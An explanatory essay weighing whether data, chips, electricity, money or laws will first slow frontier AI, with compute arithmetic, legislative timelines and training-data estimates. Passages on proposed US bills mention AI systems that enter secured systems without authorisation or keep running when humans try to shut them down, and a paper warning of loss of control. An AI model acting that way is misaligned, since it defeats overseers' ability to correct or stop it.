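# What will first constrain frontier AI development: data, chips, power and money, or governance?

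## What would it mean for something to constrain frontier AI first?

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The frontier developers are the handful of companies that lead this work, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Much of their progress has come from training each generation of models with far more computing power, or compute, than the one before. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at about fivefold a year since 2020.

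Growth at that rate cannot last indefinitely. Developers might run short of training data, chips, electricity or money. They might also face government restrictions or choose to limit themselves. Which of these happens first matters because a power shortage slows careful and reckless projects alike, at a time nobody chose, while lawmakers can at least try to aim a rule at dangerous projects. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which constraint came first, because "first" is ambiguous.

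### What a training run consumes

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which software adjusts as the model processes examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. When people use the trained model, the process is called inference.

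A frontier training run is the training of one such model at the largest scale a developer can manage. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of computing alone at about $500 million, and expect $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, and that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The dashboard's more recent figure is 3.5-fold a year.

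A run also takes time to complete, and it has a lead time, which is the wait between ordering what it needs and being able to use it. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million US homes, takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's figures.

The final training run uses only a small part of a developer's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, and that in 2024 most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about twenty times the cost of the $500 million run above. A shortage could therefore reduce the number of experiments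 or slow service for customers long before it shrinks the largest run.

### The arithmetic of compute

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a formula for estimating it from the hardware:

**training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × duration**

Speed is the chip's theoretical maximum in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum the chips reach in practice. They fall short of it because they spend part of the time waiting for memory or for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical utilisation for large runs.

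Take 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that serves as the field's usual yardstick. Each can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the common 16-bit precision. Let them run at 40% utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The formula matches Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At 40% utilisation, it gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI gives in its 2024 analysis of whether training could keep growing until 2030. The invented example is also about the right size, since the largest run on record in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs may be missing from the record, because public data on closed models have been thin since early 2025.

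The same run also needs power and data. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis allows 1,700 watts per H100 at peak, including cooling and supporting equipment, so 100,000 of them need 170 megawatts. Multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), and then by six, gives a second estimate of compute. By that estimate, a model with a trillion weights would reach 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after about 58 trillion tokens.

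If the run grows fourfold a year, the rate in the 2024 analysis, after four years it will be 256 times as large, or about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A developer that added H100s and changed nothing else would need 25.6 million of them. That is more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (chips of all kinds, counted by their computing power relative to one H100). The run would need 44 gigawatts of power, about the combined capacity of all US data centres in 2024.

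In practice, all the terms of the formula have been growing together. Epoch AI split a past trend of about 4.2-fold growth a year into 1.69-fold growth in the number of chips, 1.53-fold in the duration of runs and 1.41-fold in the speed of each chip. These multiply to about 3.6 rather than 4.2, partly because some models are missing one figure or another. Utilisation may also have risen by a tenth a year, but it cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from it.

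The length of training runs is also limited. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, training compute can keep growing even though run length does not, but developers must add chips faster than before to maintain the old pace.

### Binding constraints

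A binding constraint is the input or rule that now limits how fast development goes, so that relaxing it alone would speed development up. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s but its site can supply only 102 megawatts, enough to run 60,000 of them. Buying more chips would not help, but another 34 megawatts would let the company run 20,000 more of the chips it already has. Once the site reaches 170 megawatts, all the chips are running, more power would not help, and chips become the binding constraint.

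A Stanford course page describes computing capacity as a chain that grows only as fast as its weakest link. In late 2025, for example, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company's problem was power, and that he might have "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025) reported.

However, the chain is a bit too rigid as a picture of the whole industry, because companies can work around a weak link by training for longer or renting chips from a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic, which was short of chips, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

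A constraint can also bind while growth stays on trend. The past growth rate of four- or fivefold a year may have been the fastest that suppliers and investors would allow.

### Shortage, slowdown, stop

"Constrain" has at least three meanings in this debate.

The weakest kind of constraint is a shortage, where developers would buy more of an input at today's price but cannot get it. Such shortages were common in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while demand for its coding assistant surged. The hourly rental price of AI chips rose by about 30%. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for model output at current prices grows roughly tenfold a year, while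 the capacity to produce it grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure rests on rough proxies, and Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain.

A shortage can be mistaken for weak demand. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its forecast for capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centres) from $175 billion to $170 billion. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* attributes the cut to outside suppliers who were late with computing capacity, in a quarter when revenue from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rose 48%. Because the definition of a shortage depends on today's price, a high enough price can also end one without adding any chips, and the buyers who drop out are then constrained by money.

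In a slowdown, by contrast, compute still grows, but more slowly than before. Whether growth has slowed depends on the trend it is compared with. Over four years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 256, and fivefold annual growth multiplies it by 625. A developer that keeps up fourfold growth is therefore on schedule by the first trend and far behind by the second. The answer also depends on whose compute is measured. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI chips. They can do this only by taking a larger share of that supply, and Epoch AI expects them to run out of room to do so within a few years. Their growth would then fall towards the industry's slower rate. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" at that point, since even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

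In the strongest sense, a constraint stops growth entirely. The OECD scenarios for 2030 that Bengio and colleagues present distinguish this from a slowdown. The "progress stalls" scenario compares AI to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. The "progress slows" scenario compares it to antibiotic discovery, which continued after the 1960s but at a slower rate. Both scenarios describe AI capabilities, which need not grow at the same rate as the compute used.

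A hypothetical developer illustrates how much the three meanings can differ. Its first training run has size 1, and its runs have always grown fourfold.

| Year | Run size on trend | Actual run size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Nothing unusual |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Its supplier delivered too few chips, so it trained for longer |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | The grid connection for its new site came late |
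| 3 | 64 | 16 | Electricity was still short |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | A new law forbade any larger run |

Which factor constrained this company first depends on what "constrain" means. Chips were the first to run short, in year 1. Electricity was the first to slow the company down, in year 2, and the law was the first to stop it.

If parliament had passed the law in year 1, with the same cap of 16, nothing in the table would change, because the company would not have reached the cap until year 3. A rule can be in force for years before it binds, so the date of a statute is a poor guide to when governance began to constrain anyone.

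Published forecasts sometimes use "first" in yet another sense. To judge which constraint was likely to bind first, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 the largest training run that each input would permit in 2030 and compared the results. An input can have the lowest ceiling for 2030 and still be plentiful today. Epoch AI also did not consider whether anyone would be willing to pay for such runs, so its ranking left out money.

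### Hard limits and governance

The candidates fall into two groups, hard limits and governance. A hard limit is a limit on data, chips, electricity or money that holds whether or not anyone decides to restrain AI, such as a three-year waiting list for electrical transformers. Governance covers the laws, official orders and companies' safety rules that deliberately restrain AI development, such as a legal cap on training runs or a developer's decision to halt a run it considers unsafe.

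A "hard" limit can be temporary. According to the 2024 analysis, a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead. Many of these limits are therefore limits on what money can buy by a certain date.

Some cases fit neither group well. A town council might refuse a permit for a data centre because residents dislike the noise. The developer ends up short of electricity and buildings, which looks like a hard limit, but the shortage results from a decision by officials who may have no view on AI. Mint lists electricity shortages and local opposition side by side as obstacles to data centres, and the difference may matter little to a company waiting to plug in its chips. An export ban on advanced chips is also deliberate, but its purpose may be to keep chips from a rival country rather than to slow AI as such, and the developers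 it affects experience it as a chip shortage. Whether governance seems to constrain AI early, late or not at all may therefore depend on whether refused permits and export bans count as governance or as shortages, and classifying them requires knowing who refused what, and why.

The claim at issue is that laws and voluntary restraint will trail technical progress until the leading developers reach a physical or economic limit. Data, chips, electricity or money would then cause the first marked slowdown in the growth of their compute, and governance would catch up afterwards, if at all. A marked slowdown is a better test of the claim than a shortage or a complete stop, because an industry that grows several-fold a year is nearly always short of something, and a complete stop could be many years away.

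## Why might governance arrive later than the physical and economic limits?

The expectation that hard limits will slow frontier AI before any law does rests on an older idea from technology policy: lawmakers tend to respond to a new technology only after it has spread. For AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI capability grows exponentially.
2. Laws take years to write and bring into force, and they do not come faster because the technology does.
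3. Companies and states that stop while their rivals carry on lose ground, so few will stop of their own accord.
4. Clear evidence of harm comes late, once the technology is in wide use.
5. Therefore the first effective brake on frontier development will be a shortage of data, chips, electricity or money.

Even if the four premises hold, they show only that governance will trail the technology. To show that a physical or economic limit will arrive before governance does, we need separate evidence about supply.

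### Collingridge's dilemma

The premise that evidence comes late goes back to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that early on, when society can still control a technology, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In one of his examples, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

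Controlling an established technology is hard largely for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how more groups acquire a stake in a technology as it spreads. By the time the evidence supports regulation, these groups are strong enough to obstruct it.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, and Genus and Stirling complain that researchers cite him more often than they engage with his remedies. He advised keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate error. He also preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI fits this last preference badly, since a handful of companies run it from some of the largest data centres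 in the world.

### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, contributed most to the premise that law moves more slowly than technology. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he describes the "pacing problem" as one "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

His chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) goes further, arguing that technology is accelerating while law, if anything, is slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, regulators must complete more and more analysis before issuing a rule, and courts can take years over a single case. These delays leave some problems under obsolete rules and others under none.

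Marchant's examples include a 1958 US law that banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to think that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996. In the Microsoft antitrust case, an appeals court judged conduct that was already six years old, which the judges said seemed an eternity in the computer industry. Marchant calls such evidence anecdotal, and it cannot show how often law lags or by how much.

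He also did not treat the pace of law as fixed. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), the book that contains his chapter, devotes a third of its contents to possible solutions. They include quicker procedures for uncontroversial rules, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and broad principles that regulators can apply to products nobody has invented yet.

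*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives two further reasons why governance may lag behind technology: developers know more about their technology than the officials who govern it, and interest groups lobby to protect what they have. The survey also warns that AI could widen this gap in other fields, because faster science would bring more dangerous technologies for governments to deal with.

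Marchant's problem and Collingridge's dilemma need different remedies. A parliament that passed laws faster would narrow the gap that worries Marchant, but it would still have to act before anyone knew which harms to prevent.

### The argument in AI policy

Several recent works apply these ideas to AI. *The Moral Check* (2026), for example, draws AI capability as an exponential curve and institutional oversight as a straight line, so the gap between them grows without limit. The drawing illustrates the problem but does not measure it. Researchers can measure training compute or the length of tasks a model completes, but oversight has no comparable unit, and a single statute can change it suddenly.

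The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. A law can also go out of date during that time. Some current rules apply only to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more compute for inference, which a training compute threshold may miss.

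*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses what an earlier international report called the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances before much scientific evidence exists. Rules made early may prove unnecessary or miss the real danger, but harm may occur while policymakers wait for evidence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research suggesting that many risks of generative AI have already become apparent only after wide deployment.

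*The Closing Window* (2026), the most pessimistic of these works, warns that governments could lose all ability to restrain AI, even if everyone by then agreed that restraint was necessary. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and researchers keep publishing methods for spreading a training run across many sites, which would make large runs harder to find and stop. Nobody knows how much hardware would be too much, so the paper recommends acting before the signals are clear.

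Competition can keep developers from pausing even when they would all prefer a joint pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each gain 3 if both pause and 2 if both continue. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 2 instead of 3. Something similar appears in company policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

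However, a law that bound both developers would give them the outcome they prefer. Competition between companies therefore explains why voluntary restraint is weak, but it also gives companies a reason to want a law. It explains slow legislation only where the rivals are in different countries, or lawmakers believe they are. According to an Associated Press report that WPXI carried in December 2026, President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry, which he regards as critical to global competition.

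### How long AI laws have taken

The premise that law moves at a roughly fixed pace is the easiest to test, because every law has dates.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Duties begin | From proposal to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
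| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Illinois SB 315: audits | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | 2028 | 1½ to 3 years |

The EU AI Act is the best example of governance arriving late. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them later, and ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, in November 2022. The Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed in August. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could not fine the developers of those models until August 2026.

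The EU then delayed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by another 16 months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for a further group of systems, 2 August 2028. The delay is good evidence that laws can arrive late, but weaker evidence about frontier development, because these duties mostly concern how companies use AI rather than how they train the largest models.

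California moved much faster. SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, took effect about a year after it was introduced. But the process took nearly two years if counted from February 2024, when a more demanding bill, SB 1047, was introduced. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, reports that New York and Illinois have since replicated SB 53. New York's law requires companies to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News, and its main duties begin in January 2027.

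The slowest case in the table therefore took more than six times as long as the fastest, and the pace of lawmaking varies widely. This is possibly because lawmakers can agree quickly on publication and reporting, while rules that restrict what companies may do take longer, but five cases are too few to establish this. If it is true, the laws that arrive soonest are also the least likely to slow AI development, since a developer can publish a safety framework and still train as large a model as it likes.

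Even a short delay can matter when capability grows exponentially. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audits it requires begin in 2028, about 18 months later. Researchers often track capability by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts its doubling time at roughly four months. The growth over the delay would then be:

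**growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) = 2^(18 ÷ 4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23**

If the best model could complete eight-hour tasks when the governor signed, its successors would complete tasks of about 180 hours, or more than a month of full-time work, when the audits began. Growth would be only sixfold at the slower rate reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. It found that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so its present tests could not confirm most of the growth in this example.

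The law could still be useful after a 23-fold change. A duty to audit applies to whatever model a company has in 2028, and it becomes outdated only if auditors can no longer test such models properly. A rule that listed particular capabilities or set a fixed compute threshold would become outdated much sooner.

### What the new Congress may pass

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier models at the end of 2026, but the November elections made such a law more likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Several bills are already waiting, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes each of them.

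The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, has the broadest support, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the disclosure duties in state law, that power could stop a training run.

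Bipartisan support may not last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only less strict state laws. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

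Other proposals would restrain development more directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would make models capable of recursive self-improvement illegal until federal safeguards are in place.

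Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Such a rule might leave the pace of development unchanged for years and then halt a system within hours. Senator Mark Warner's milder SAFE AI Act would set up a federal process for testing and verifying models.

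The president, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, could veto any of these. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, the party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

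Democrats could still attach AI rules to one of the routine bills that Congress must pass every year. Members of both parties were already trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the policy analyst Ed Mills, who thinks the probability of legislation "is much higher than people anticipate".

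Congress could also avoid a veto by passing a law the president would sign. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto as an opening for light rules that don't interfere with innovation. Such a law might come soon, but it would probably do little to slow frontier development. Congress also has no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules, according to the report that WPXI carried.

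### Crises and anticipation

Estimates of how long legislation normally takes may not hold after a disaster. Marchant himself noted that legislatures often prioritize an issue only after a crisis. Mills thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and WilmerHale cites a high-profile AI-enabled cyberattack as an example of an event that could speed up federal and state legislation.

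This reply weakens the premise that law moves at a fixed pace, but it leaves the premise that evidence comes late partly intact, because a law that needs a disaster arrives after the disaster. There are a few better counterexamples, in which people held back a technology before it hurt anyone. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how scientists halted early experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s while experts assessed the danger, and how the US government later froze funding for work that made lethal flu viruses more transmissible.

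In both cases the researchers belonged to a small community and depended heavily on public money, so officials could stop the work by withholding grants. Frontier AI also involves few organisations, but their money is mostly private. The article places AI among the hardest technologies to control because the term covers so many activities that lawmakers may regulate the wrong one.

The article's wider history is more encouraging. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before regulating their emissions, but the rules did catch up, and nuclear power and aviation became far safer than critics in the 1970s expected. In a European survey, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), one expert called the claim that regulation must lag "an old argument and not universally true". But catching up is good enough only when the damage in the meantime is reversible. Smog clears once cars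 are cleaner, whereas *The Closing Window* warns of a loss of control that governments could not undo.

A law can also affect behaviour before it takes effect. As the introduction to Marchant and colleagues notes, people often settle disputes according to what they expect a court to decide, and companies can likewise act on a statute they expect to pass. WilmerHale advises AI companies to test their systems against the leading bills now rather than wait for enactment. A developer that spends two years building a data centre has good reason to consider what the law will be when it opens.

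Investors may react sooner still. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the November elections, and the Reuters report attributes the fall to fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and that the huge spending on AI would not pay off. If the first fear made capital more expensive, governance would slow the industry, but the constraint would look like a shortage of money. The two causes are hard to separate, and one bad week on the stock market is weak evidence that any developer changed its plans. The effect also depends on investors believing that a strict law will pass, and the likely veto makes that harder to believe.

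### Behind the technology, ahead of the bottleneck

The most serious weakness in the argument is the inference that a law that lags AI progress will also lag the physical and economic limits. Governance comes first if a law begins to restrain developers before a shortage markedly slows development. That could happen even if the law is far behind the technology.

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that growing investment cannot sustain the present pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI achieves a transformative commercial success by then. If a federal bill were introduced in January 2027 and moved as fast as SB 53, it would take effect in early 2028, about a year before that limit.

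A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years from the start of the process. The same bill would then arrive between 2031 and 2033, after funding had tightened. This is a rough judgement rather than a study, but presidential vetoes alone could cause much of that delay. If the president vetoed every strict bill and Congress failed to override him, no strict bill could be signed until his successor took office in January 2029.

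The date of the hard limit is just as uncertain, and the limit may take effect gradually. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. On past trends, a company would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would push that to about 2035. Even then, training runs could keep growing at the old rate for a while, because a company can devote a larger share of its chips to them. A gradual limit would leave lawmakers more time than a sudden one.

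Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, expects demand for compute to exceed supply for years, because the people who license power stations and expand chip factories are too sceptical about future demand. If so, the shortages of 2026 would persist, but they would not necessarily slow AI development markedly. A law that came two or three years late could still constrain development before a marked slowdown, provided it restricted training rather than only requiring companies to publish information about it.

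## Will developers run out of training data?

The text used to train language models comes mostly from web pages that people wrote for other reasons, so a developer cannot order ten times as much of it. New factories and power stations, by contrast, can increase the supply of chips and electricity.

Larger training runs have needed more text because a model with more weights can capture more patterns only if it sees enough examples. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured this by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to each model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token:

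**loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as N grows and the third shrinks as D grows, so a developer that increases only N or only D soon gains very little.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with a fixed compute budget should increase weights and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%.

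Compute is roughly six times the weights multiplied by the tokens, so the rule gives the amount of text that a run needs:

**tokens = √(20 × compute ÷ 6)**

A run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, like the 100,000-chip example at the start, needs about 34 trillion tokens. If compute grew fourfold each year, a run four years later would use 256 times as much compute and need 16 times as much text, or about 550 trillion tokens.

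Developers often use more text than this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 is best only for a fixed training budget. Many developers prefer to "overtrain" a smaller model on extra text because a smaller model costs less to run for customers.

### How much text there is

Researchers at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of the supply. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, tried to count all the text that people have written and made public, and they revised their count in 2024. The revised version starts from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

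250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Varying each figure within its plausible range gave a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then adjusted the total for quality and repetition. Much of the web is repetitive or badly written, and they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without losing much. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which they treated as multiplying the supply by three to five. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times gives about 300 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, gives the same central estimate, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

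If past trends continue, a single training run would use the whole supply of training data in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Overtraining models on five times the optimal number of tokens per weight would bring that date forward to 2027.

The first version of the paper, in 2022, projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that good training text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave an estimate of only about 10 trillion tokens. Later research found that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, and that repeating text in training did little harm. The estimate rose about thirtyfold in two years, mostly because researchers learned to use existing text better, and it could rise again for the same reason.

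The forecast of 2028 still looks reasonable in 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that training datasets grow 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026 would reach the low estimate of 100 trillion in 2027, the central estimate in the second half of 2028, and the high estimate of 1,000 trillion in late 2029. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may already use larger datasets than DeepSeek, in which case they would reach these totals sooner.

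Elon Musk has claimed that AI developers have exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes both claims. Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's figure. But the 300 trillion tokens include repeats, and the unique text may amount to only 100 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's dataset would be a third of that.

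Progress would continue for a time after developers ran out of new text. They could train larger models on the same dataset, which Epoch AI estimates could bring gains equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off.

### Repeating the same text

According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on new text, but that the gains from further repetition fall quickly. Epoch AI's estimate already includes this benefit, so repetition can extend the supply further only if developers find better ways to reuse text.

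In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with only 200 million training tokens but unlimited compute. With standard methods, extra passes over the data eventually made the model worse, because it memorised the text instead of learning patterns that also hold in new text. They prevented this by greatly strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well.

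If that saving held for frontier models, it would postpone a shortage by about 20 months at the recent growth rate of datasets. That is far from certain, since DeepSeek's dataset is 165,000 times as large as the one in these experiments. The estimate also assumes unlimited compute, which no developer has. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best recipe for repeated data can require so many sequential training steps that it becomes impractical under a deadline. Its experiments were also small, with at most 3 billion tokens.

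### Images, video and private text

Models can also learn from images and video. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of text and its videos to 1,350 trillion, if one image or one second of video counts as about 30 tokens. They conclude that this is too little to prevent a shortage.

Epoch AI has since become more optimistic. Its 2024 analysis of scaling to 2030 projected that images, video and audio would roughly triple the supply, whereas *AI in 2030* suggests they could increase it tenfold or more. At the recent growth rate, a tripling would allow 13 more months of growth and a tenfold increase 28 months. However, both figures depend on how much text a given amount of video can replace in training, which nobody knows. The answer may also vary by subject, since traffic footage might teach a model a lot about driving but almost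 nothing about contract law.

Private text is plentiful but difficult to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, and that adding both to the public web would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. But training on people's private messages would violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The platforms also belong to competing companies, so no developer is likely to get all of the text.

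Paying people to write more would be very expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Text written by models

AI models write much faster than people. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. If this synthetic text were as useful as human text, developers could easily avoid a shortage.

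The main danger is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of human writing. Suppose people use an idiom in one sentence out of 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. Even if the model uses the idiom as often as people do, there is a 37% chance that none of its sentences contains it. A successor trained only on those sentences could not learn the idiom, and further rare material would disappear with each generation.

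Villalobos and colleagues report that developers can reduce collapse by mixing synthetic text with human text. In the example, if the successor also trained on the original text, its training data would include the idiom again. Collapse is therefore mainly a danger for developers who discard human data or can no longer tell it apart from model output on the web.

Mixing does not solve the other problem with synthetic data. A model gains little from training on its own outputs unless something outside the model shows which of them are correct.

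### Problems with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do this. The developer gives the model a problem, the model tries to solve it many times, and a program checks each answer or runs each piece of code. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards rather than by imitating examples.

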